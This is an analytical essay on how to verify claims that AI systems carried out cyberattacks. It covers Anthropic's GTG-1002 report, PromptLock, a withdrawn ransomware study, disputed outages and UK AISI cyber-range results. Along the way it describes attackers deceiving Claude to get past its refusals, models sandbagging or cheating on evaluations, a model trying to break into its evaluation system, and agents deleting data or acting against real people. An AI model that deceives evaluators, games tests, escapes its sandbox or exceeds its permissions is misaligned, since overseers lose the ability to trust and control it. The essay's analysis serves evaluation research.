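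Anthropic said the speed of the operation proved that an autonomous model was at work. Its summary first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second, so the original figure was too high by a factor of at least a few hundred. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person typing, so software must have sent the requests. But the operators' framework could have sent them while making most of the decisions itself.

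Tentler instead doubted that the models were good enough. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he could not believe attackers were getting results from them that other users could not. Other people had similar trouble with Claude. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), published the same month, compared Claude Code with a specialised security agent on competition puzzles. Claude Code systematically refused tasks that the other agent completed, even when told that the work was educational. But it had refused these tasks rather than failed at them, and GTG-1002 had put considerable effort into deceiving Claude.

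The campaign also did not need Claude to be very reliable. If "a handful" means five, the attackers succeeded against about one target in six, and people checked the work along the way.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked what AI had added. Nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well, or how often people had to intervene. Her question is harder to answer than Tentler's objection. A capability check can't answer it, because knowing that Claude could have done a task doesn't show that Claude, rather than a standard scanning tool, made the difference.

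Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd. She thought Chinese state hackers who wanted secrecy would use a private model, since a large American company was likely to catch them, and she suggested that these hackers had wanted to be seen. CyberScoop's article offers no evidence for this explanation beyond the odd choice of tool.

### The check as it stood in November 2025

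A verifier would first have needed to know which version of Claude the attackers used, and Anthropic did not name it. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, so the attackers must have started with an older model. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists the likely candidates' scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 each scored 38% and Sonnet 4 scored 35%, compared with 55% for Sonnet 4.5.

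A verifier who relied only on Anthropic's latest official test results would have rejected its GTG-1002 report. Six weeks before that report, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* said that feedback from expert testers suggested the model could not carry out mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. On five simulated networks, no Claude model obtained even one of the critical assets it was sent to steal, which Anthropic called a critical gap. If the newest model could not run such an operation, its weaker predecessors presumably couldn't either. The card's wording looks strange in hindsight, because Anthropic had detected the campaign about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5.

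The two documents can be reconciled because they describe different set-ups. In the card's network tests, Claude worked alone from an ordinary command line, while GTG-1002 had purpose-built software and human supervisors. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had already described tests showing how much such software could matter. The tests covered six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without special software, no model completed a multistage attack on any network. With Incalmo, a program developed at Carnegie Mellon University to turn broad decisions into working commands, models succeeded on nine of the ten. One of the six models was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was well out of date by September 2025.

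Human supervision can matter just as much, even if it takes only minutes. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five stages and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. Working alone, it has a 0.7^5, or about 17%, chance of completing all five. If a person notices each failure and has the model try once more, the chance of passing each stage rises to 1 − 0.3^2 = 91%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 0.91^5, or about 62%. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. A test of the model working alone is therefore weak evidence of what it can do with a competent supervisor, even if the supervisor does very little of the work.

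UK government tests offered only indirect help in checking Anthropic's report. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested the steps of self-replication, not spying on company networks. Work at New York University was a closer match. CyberScoop notes that researchers there had used a public version of ChatGPT in a similar framework to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

The table compares each stage that Anthropic described with results published by that month.

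| Claimed stage | Published evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting and mapping networks | Network tasks and simulations in which models had to find their own way around | Good |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 offensive security challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25; even Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on the hardest private ones | Good for ordinary flaws, poor for difficult ones |
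| Moving through a network with stolen logins | No complete attacks in the early tests without special software, nine networks out of ten with it | Good if the attackers' framework was as helpful as Incalmo |
| Taking data | Sonnet 4.5 took critical assets on some simulated networks and none on five others | Partial |
| Sorting data by intelligence value and writing reports | Not part of the cyber tests, though reading and summarising are ordinary work for a language model | Plausible |
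| Doing all of this to about 30 real organisations over several days | Simulations only, one network at a time | Weak |

The scores in the second row come from the summary *From Scripts to Strategy* by Irregular, an outside company that tested both models with Anthropic. Beaumont's complaint that the techniques were off the shelf makes the claim more plausible. Anthropic says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Graham told Congress that they used no fundamentally new methods, so Claude did not need the expert-level skills it lacked.

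A careful check in November 2025 would therefore have found the campaign possible. It would have revealed little about the campaign's scale, because none of these tests measured whether a model could sustain many attacks at once against organisations with working defences.

### What later evidence changed

Later evidence has weakened the doubt about the AI's ability more than the other doubts. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a security investor and former head of security at Mozilla, cited a Stanford experiment in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed both of the UK institute's simulated network attacks.

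Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes real operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reports that in some of them, attackers had Claude scout targets, break in and steal data autonomously. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, so attackers were getting useful work from weaker models.

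This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the new report. The Russia-linked group had targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, and Anthropic could cite a separate Microsoft investigation for part of the case. In its November report, Anthropic cited no such second source for GTG-1002.

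These cases make the 2025 claim more believable, because they show that Anthropic was later right about similar things and that attackers do use Claude this way. But the new indicators belong to other campaigns, so they don't supply the missing evidence about GTG-1002, and Easterly's question about what the AI had added in this one still has no public answer. Later writers have often treated the matter as closed. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", but its only source for the campaign is Anthropic's report.

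### Doing the work and choosing the goal

GTG-1002 was not a claimed rogue-AI event. Anthropic said from the start that people had chosen the targets and approved the important steps, and Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. But if an official had described the same break-ins as Claude attacking 30 organisations on its own, the capability check would have given the same result, because Claude's abilities do not depend on who gave it the goal. Even proof that Claude did 90% of the work, or all of it, would not have shown whether anyone had told it to.

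Accounts of the operation had already begun to exaggerate its autonomy and success. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) accurately called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". Three weeks later Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen at the hearing, said it showed that complex attacks could now run with little or no human involvement. People also used this real incident to argue for policies they already favoured. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, cited it against selling advanced chips to China, and Graham's written testimony also called for chip restrictions.

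Evidence about what Claude would do unprompted would have been more useful for rebutting the imagined version of events in which Claude went rogue. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic was judging its own products, but the campaign is consistent with its conclusion, since the operators had to lie to Claude to get its help.

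The attackers' working hours also suggested that people were involved. Klein said that the group worked roughly nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and Graham added that it took lunch breaks. An AI system acting alone would have no reason to keep this schedule. However, working hours are easy to fake, and Anthropic cited them only to support its attribution to China, alongside technical evidence that it did not publish in full.

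The instructions given to the AI are the best evidence of who set its goal. Anthropic had them because the attackers used its service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had a copy. Investigators who found only the damage could then have established that an AI system did the work without learning whether anyone had asked it to.

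## Events blamed on AI without good evidence

Anthropic had logs showing that Claude took part in the GTG-1002 break-ins. People have also blamed AI for events where nobody could produce such records, and reported that an AI-powered attack program was in real-world use when it had never attacked anyone. In the four cases below, an AI role was possible, so at least some version of each claim would have passed a capability check. A verifier who relied on that check alone risked *false acceptance*, believing a false claim because the act was possible.

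### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. PromptLock carried prompts for a freely available language model, which wrote the harmful scripts while the program ran. ESET said the program could determine by itself whether to steal files or encrypt them.

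ESET's samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. Finding a program there doesn't show that anybody used it on a victim. ESET allowed for this by calling PromptLock a proof of concept, and noted that a function for destroying data seemed unfinished. On the same day, however, Witts (2025) reported in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", which usually means that malware is being used against real victims.

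A week later, the New York University researchers who had made the program got in touch. They had built it as a prototype for an academic study called *Ransomware 3.0*. On 3 September, ESET updated its article to say that the prototype closely resembled the samples, which supported its belief that nobody had deployed PromptLock. ESET stood by the word "first", which was reasonable because a language model did write the scripts. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the program as a hazard rather than an incident because it had harmed no one.

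A capability check during that week would have supported the "in the wild" story, because models could already solve many offensive security challenges and a script that reads and encrypts files is ordinary programming. The sample was even stronger evidence, because it was a working design for the claimed attack. But the story falsely implied that there were victims. It was corrected quickly only because the makers had no reason to hide and wrote to ESET. Criminals or an intelligence agency would not have done so, and their file could have looked the same.

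### The 80% ransomware claim

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed thousands of attacks to AI. The working paper, dated 10 April 2025, came out through a cybersecurity programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of its four authors worked at Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

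The sentence behind the figure makes a weaker claim than the subtitle. As *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* quotes it, 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". This wording describes the attackers, so if a gang had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all of its attacks would count. An MIT Sloan blog post applied the figure to the attacks themselves, saying that 80% of them "now use artificial intelligence". In September, Sivesind (2025) went further in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reporting that AI had powered more than 2,272 of 2,800 incidents. He also wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that attackers were using agents to run whole campaigns, from scouting to extortion.

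Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, objected that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. He monitored many of those groups and said the claim was untrue. The paper also described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Gooding (2025) found that the paper cited CISA advisories as evidence, although none of them mentioned AI. According to Techzine, specialists could not tell how the researchers had determined that an attack involved AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, laughed at the paper's title and even more at its methods.

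MIT Sloan withdrew the paper more than six months after its date and gave the blog post a more neutral title.

A capability check would have cast doubt on only the strong version of the claim, that agents ran most attacks from start to finish in 2023 and 2024. The weak version needs no testing, since ransomware gangs can use chatbots like everyone else. None of the models in Anthropic's network tests, including one from 2024, had completed a multistage attack without special software. Attackers might have had such software, so these results don't refute the strong version, but they were reason enough to ask the authors for their evidence. The verifier must look at models that existed when the attacks happened, because much better ones were available by the time this claim was circulating in late 2025.

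The withdrawal removed the evidence for the 80% figure but did not show what the true share was. Beaumont, quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, says that companies that respond to break-ins keep finding the same old ways in, such as stolen login details and unpatched devices. This makes it unlikely that AI was running most attacks. It is weaker evidence against smaller uses of AI, because a gang that gets in with a stolen password may still use a language model to write the ransom note.

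### The deleted television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show that the broadcaster TV4 had planned to launch about a month later. According to Örn's summary of the story in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited material, and the agent then deleted the whole project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

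Örn's headline on the news site Omni nevertheless stated as fact that an AI had deleted the season. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* also ran under an alternative headline that began "Rogue AI agent". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more careful and reported on the first day that the AI claims were disputed.

A capability check has little to test here, because deleting files takes one command. A coding agent from the software company Replit had already deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and any agent with permission to change files on the server could have erased the season. The main question was therefore whether the production company had connected an agent to that server, and the only public evidence on this came from Aftonbladet's unnamed sources.

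TV4 responded within two days, blaming human error and a failed backup, Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. It postponed the premiere to 2027 because the season needed a complete re-edit. The failed backup explains the most alarming detail of the story, that nobody could restore the project, and it would have prevented recovery no matter who deleted the project. The need for a re-edit suggests that the original recordings survived.

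"Human error" could cover an employee who gave an agent too much access. TV4 ruled out that reading by denying that a rogue agent had deleted the footage, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 was investigating a failure in one of its own programmes, so its denial is not independent proof, but it had more access to the facts than anyone else who had spoken publicly. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported agent incidents and list this as one of only two that their sources contradicted.

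### The outages of November 2026

A month later, people suspected AI of causing much larger failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week in which Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase's banking systems, several Apple services and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) all broke down. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The table gives the causes that companies and officials had named by early December.

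| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Microsoft |
| 13 November | FAA | Two types of router that could not work together | L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | The bank; an FBI official traced it to a release that day |
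| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Apple |
| 17 November | NSA | Systems that did not restart after security patching | The director of national intelligence |

The most senior person to suggest that AI was the cause was Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, on Fox News on 16 November. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The longer quotation in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) shows that Mullin was repeating the words of "one guy in the tech industry", whom he would not name. Mullin's own view was that the idea "kind of makes sense to me".

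Mullin's contact thought that AI programs that write and repair code were making changes faster than older systems could absorb. Mullin compared this to altering one part of a house and having everything else shift. In the same interview, he said he was 98% certain that the country was not under cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. Lichtenberg's article still ran under a headline saying that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". Within a day, one anonymous person's guess about software maintenance had become a claimed rogue-AI event with a cabinet member's name attached.

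Others had already been suspicious. In *Could everything be broken?*, Sullivan (2026) describes meeting a stranded traveller at Newark airport whose first thought was that wars now begin with someone shutting down airspace. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and longtime critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted the companies were being fully candid. He offered no direct evidence but thought outside researchers might find some in public logs.

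A capability check would not have stopped any of this. After the Australian portal incident in June, an AI break-in at a bank or a software company was clearly possible, even if no published test resembled the FAA's network. Mullin's version required even less capability, since coding agents change software every day, and a bad change can bring down a system even if the agent does nothing its operator forbade.

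### What investigators found

The ground stop has the fullest explanation. Suspicion fell on an AI tool for planning flight routes, which, as Tangermann notes, the FAA had introduced only days earlier. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said AI was not to blame and accused L3Harris of incompetence. L3Harris (2026) published its findings on 30 November. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the company had found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The network was then overloaded with messages, and 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres became unstable.

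L3Harris's account is more believable on this point because it went against the company's interest. A cabinet secretary had just called L3Harris incompetent, so it had reason to blame somebody else's AI tool, but it blamed equipment on the network it runs. The hardware's role is still disputed. HPE, which made one of the devices, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that its product had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it.

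The evidence is thinner for the other failures. Microsoft said that its outage did not come from "AI / agents". JPMorgan Chase blamed a bug and Apple blamed an update, either of which a person or a coding agent could have written. Nobody has shown that AI wrote either, and software releases were causing outages long before AI wrote any code. The AI theory remains unsupported for these companies, though it has not been disproved.

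At least one case has an indirect link to AI. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not come back up after this patching, including the NSA's. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find the flaws, and no AI system did anything it shouldn't have.

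In the first version of the Associated Press report, Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote Senator Mark Warner, who saw "good reason to believe" that the week's disruptions were side effects of making systems safer. That explanation fits the NSA's case but not the ground stop, because replacing copper with fibre is an upgrade, not a security patch. Microsoft has not said what its faulty fix was for, and it began installing the fix in the summer, before the October alert about PHP.

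The government said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. But soon afterwards, on 24 November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who. A verifier could not have settled that case from the innocent explanations for the other incidents.

### When almost every claim passes

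A capability check is useful only if false claims fail it more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every true claim passes and one false claim in ten does too. A pass then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 10, which raises a 10% chance to about 53%. If AI systems improve until nine false claims in ten pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, which raises a 10% chance to about 11%. Passing the check is then very weak evidence for the claim, even if the verifier carried it out correctly.

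AI systems can already delete files and write malicious scripts. False claims tend to involve such acts, because people blame AI for things they have heard it can do. Coleman (2026) reasons this way in *The White House Said It Was Not AI Before Anyone Had Checked*, a personal newsletter. He lists real intrusions by AI agents from the previous months beside airport outages in July, August and September, and presents the November failures as the next step in the pattern. The real intrusions make an AI cause somewhat more likely. But the airport outages support the theory only if AI caused them too, and he doesn't show that it did.

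His complaint about the White House is fairer. When officials first ruled out AI, the FAA and L3Harris were still looking for the root cause of the ground stop, so the same government had put out both Mullin's theory and the denial before the cause was known. In *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*, a hostile account of Mullin's week, Neal (2026) reports that the senior White House aide Stephen Miller had other officials take over explaining the outages.

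The administration wanted people to calm down. If it had wanted a pretext, it would have had a frightened public, a cabinet member who had blamed superintelligence on television, and a claim that no capability check could rule out. L3Harris published the router finding 17 days after the ground stop.

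## A simulated network attack that models learned to finish

A failed capability check can also mislead, because it can lead to *false dismissal*, which means rejecting a true claim because the act seemed impossible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an unusually clear record of how that could happen. It tested successive models on the same simulated attack on a company network and was open about the test's limits. Even so, anyone who took its latest result at the time as the most that models could do would have been wrong several times in 2026.

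### The network and its 32 steps

AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, is a cyber range of about 20 machines across four subnets, which are separate sections of one network. The model starts with access to the network and must gain full control. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A run with Claude Opus 4.6 that used its full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July 2026.

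The two main scores are the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs that reach the end. AISI also plots the average against the number of tokens used, which shows whether a model was still advancing when it ran out of tokens. The plot can't show why a model stalls. AISI notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

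### Eight months of results

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and, like every earlier model, never reached the end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. Opus 4.6's results had therefore given little reason to expect that the next model would finish.

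Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts by the end of April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With so few runs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview had improved. The range simulates an attack on a network that runs industrial equipment. The April version failed to complete the attack, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range, so its failure was little evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

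*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that by July Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently and fully compromise AISI's simulated company network. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.

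AISI had meanwhile spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

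GPT-6.2 Astra finished the simulated attack in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that his team had expected the cyber range to last "a lot longer".

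AISI expects to test other companies' leading models on its new ranges too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from December, compares an open-weight model with Anthropic's model from June. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.

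The table shows what a verifier could have got wrong by treating the published results as a limit.

| Published results at the time | What a verifier might have called impossible | What proved otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: no model had finished The Last Ones | An AI system taking over a small, weakly defended company network by itself | Mythos Preview, in April |
| April: Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower | An AI system completing an attack on a simulated industrial network | A newer version of the same model, in May |
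| July: the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Opus 4.5 | A full takeover by a model that anyone can download | Kimi K3, later in the year |
| July: the best models finished ranges with planted weaknesses | A takeover of a better-protected network with no planted weakness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in December |

The last denial would have been the least excusable, because OpenAI warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". A developer's statement about what it can't rule out is more useful for checking a claim than a list of tests its model failed.

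### Why the scores came out low

Small token budgets are one cause. AISI compares models over several years using a set of shorter hacking tasks, each limited to 2.5 million tokens, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

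*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped such a run about 3% of the way through. Time limits can also stop a run before it finishes. *AgentCyberRange* allowed its agents two hours, but the GPT-6.2 Astra run that made the headlines took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

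Weak software around a model can hide even more of its capability. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. The firm then gave better attack software to the 15th-place model, which then matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. From the first results, a verifier would have concluded that 17 of the 18 models could not carry out such an attack, and would have been wrong about at least one.

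Poor elicitation also includes giving up too early. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's shorter tasks but attempted them after the testers tried again a few times. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

Safeguards can make a stronger model look weaker. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get around their rules on hacking. Astra, the newer model, refused 91.5% of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An outsider who didn't know about the safeguards would get less help from Astra and could easily conclude that hacking ability had fallen, though it had risen sharply in Irregular's tests. AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy, so its results are a better guide to what the models can do than to what a member of the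 public could get them to do.

### Models that treat a test as a test

A model might also fail on purpose. If it recognises that it is in a test and expects a high score to bring restrictions, it has a reason to hide what it can do. A developer could also train a model to do badly when outsiders examine it. Deliberate failure is harder to correct for than a small budget, because the model can keep failing however many attempts and tokens the testers allow. Mahran's proof about what an examiner can detect suggests that behavioural testing alone is unlikely ever to rule it out.

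The results from The Last Ones don't look like deliberate failure. Models got further when they used more tokens, as one would expect if they were trying to finish but were limited by the number of tokens available. Later models from the same companies completed the attack, which would be strange if those models were failing deliberately to appear harmless. But a model that understood the test well enough could imitate slow progress, so the results are only modest evidence against deliberate failure.

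METR (2026) measured a different kind of misbehaviour, cheating, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but the model may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so counting them as failures may understate its ability.

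Cheating on an evaluation is relevant to a claim about a break-in, because much of what an intruder does is get around barriers. Epoch AI describes a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge. The model tried to get into the system running the evaluation and set off a security alert. That attempt was the most important thing the model did, and a score that recorded only whether it solved the challenge would have left it out.

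### Why extending the trend was not enough

A careful verifier might extend the trend to allow for progress since the last test. AISI measures that trend by how long an expert would take to do the hacking tasks that models can do. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted.

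A rough calculation shows the size of the error. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To get from there to eight hours:

480 minutes ÷ 16 minutes = 30 ≈ 2^4.9, or 4.9 doublings

4.9 × 8 months ≈ 39 months

4.9 × 4.7 months ≈ 23 months

By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Comparing the two models somewhat exaggerates how surprising this was, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time and six tasks are a small sample. Still, a verifier who had used the faster of AISI's two trends would not have expected this ability until the second half of 2027.

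Epoch AI found a similar break with a different measure, its cyber index, which tracks how well models can develop exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws) and use them to get into realistic systems. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews arguments that Mythos was not such a leap, including that GPT-5.5 did just as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous. It does not support denying that an AI system carried out an attack, because it means that two companies had a model that might have done it.

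Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the next-generation GPT-6 Astra. Average success on a set of full attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On tasks that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 17% to 39% in the "hard" category, while neither model solved any in the "elite" category above it. A verifier who used GPT-5.6 Sol's scores after GPT-6 Astra existed would have understated the best available ability by about half.

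New tests take a long time to build. Zero Energy took five months, slightly longer than AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, so on that trend alone models would have been able to handle tasks twice as long by the time it was ready. Testing can also stop. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers could keep improving their models in the meantime.

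### How much ten failures can rule out

Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones. That sounds conclusive, but ten attempts can miss a considerable ability. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to estimate which success rates are reasonably compatible with a small number of trials. When there are no successes in n attempts, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

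For ten attempts with no successes, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or about 28%. A model with a 28% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 4% of the time, but ten failures are not enough to comfortably rule that rate out. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had only five attempts each with the full budget of 100 million tokens, so their upper limit is 43%.

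Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, and a test that small could easily have missed this ability. If the model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts would produce no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10). AISI and its American partner would then have reported that the model could not finish the range, and a verifier might still believe that no open-weight model could.

More attempts would help, but it would take 381 failures in a row to bring the Wilson limit below 1%. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 381 runs would cost about $32,000 for one model on one range.

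A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts and 99.999% over 1,200, by the same formula as in the 500-run example. At the same price, 1,200 attempts would cost about $102,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. The 381 straight failures would therefore still be compatible with near-certain success for an attacker who made 1,200 attempts.

Real attempts are less independent than that. A model that lacks essential knowledge will fail in the same place every time, and a company that notices the first attempt may block the rest. Attempts against different companies are more independent, because each company has its own weak points and staff. A claim that an AI system broke into some company is therefore much harder to dismiss than a claim that it broke into a particular bank on its first try.

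The Wilson limit also accounts only for chance. It assumes that the model would do about as well in the real attack as in the test, so it doesn't allow for a small budget, poor software or deliberate failure in the test. Running its 15th-placed model a thousand more times with the original software would have made Booz Allen more certain of a misleading answer.

### Targets that cannot fight back

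These problems make models look weaker than they are, but the ranges also have features that make them look stronger. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The April result does not support a claim that an AI system broke into a well-guarded ministry.

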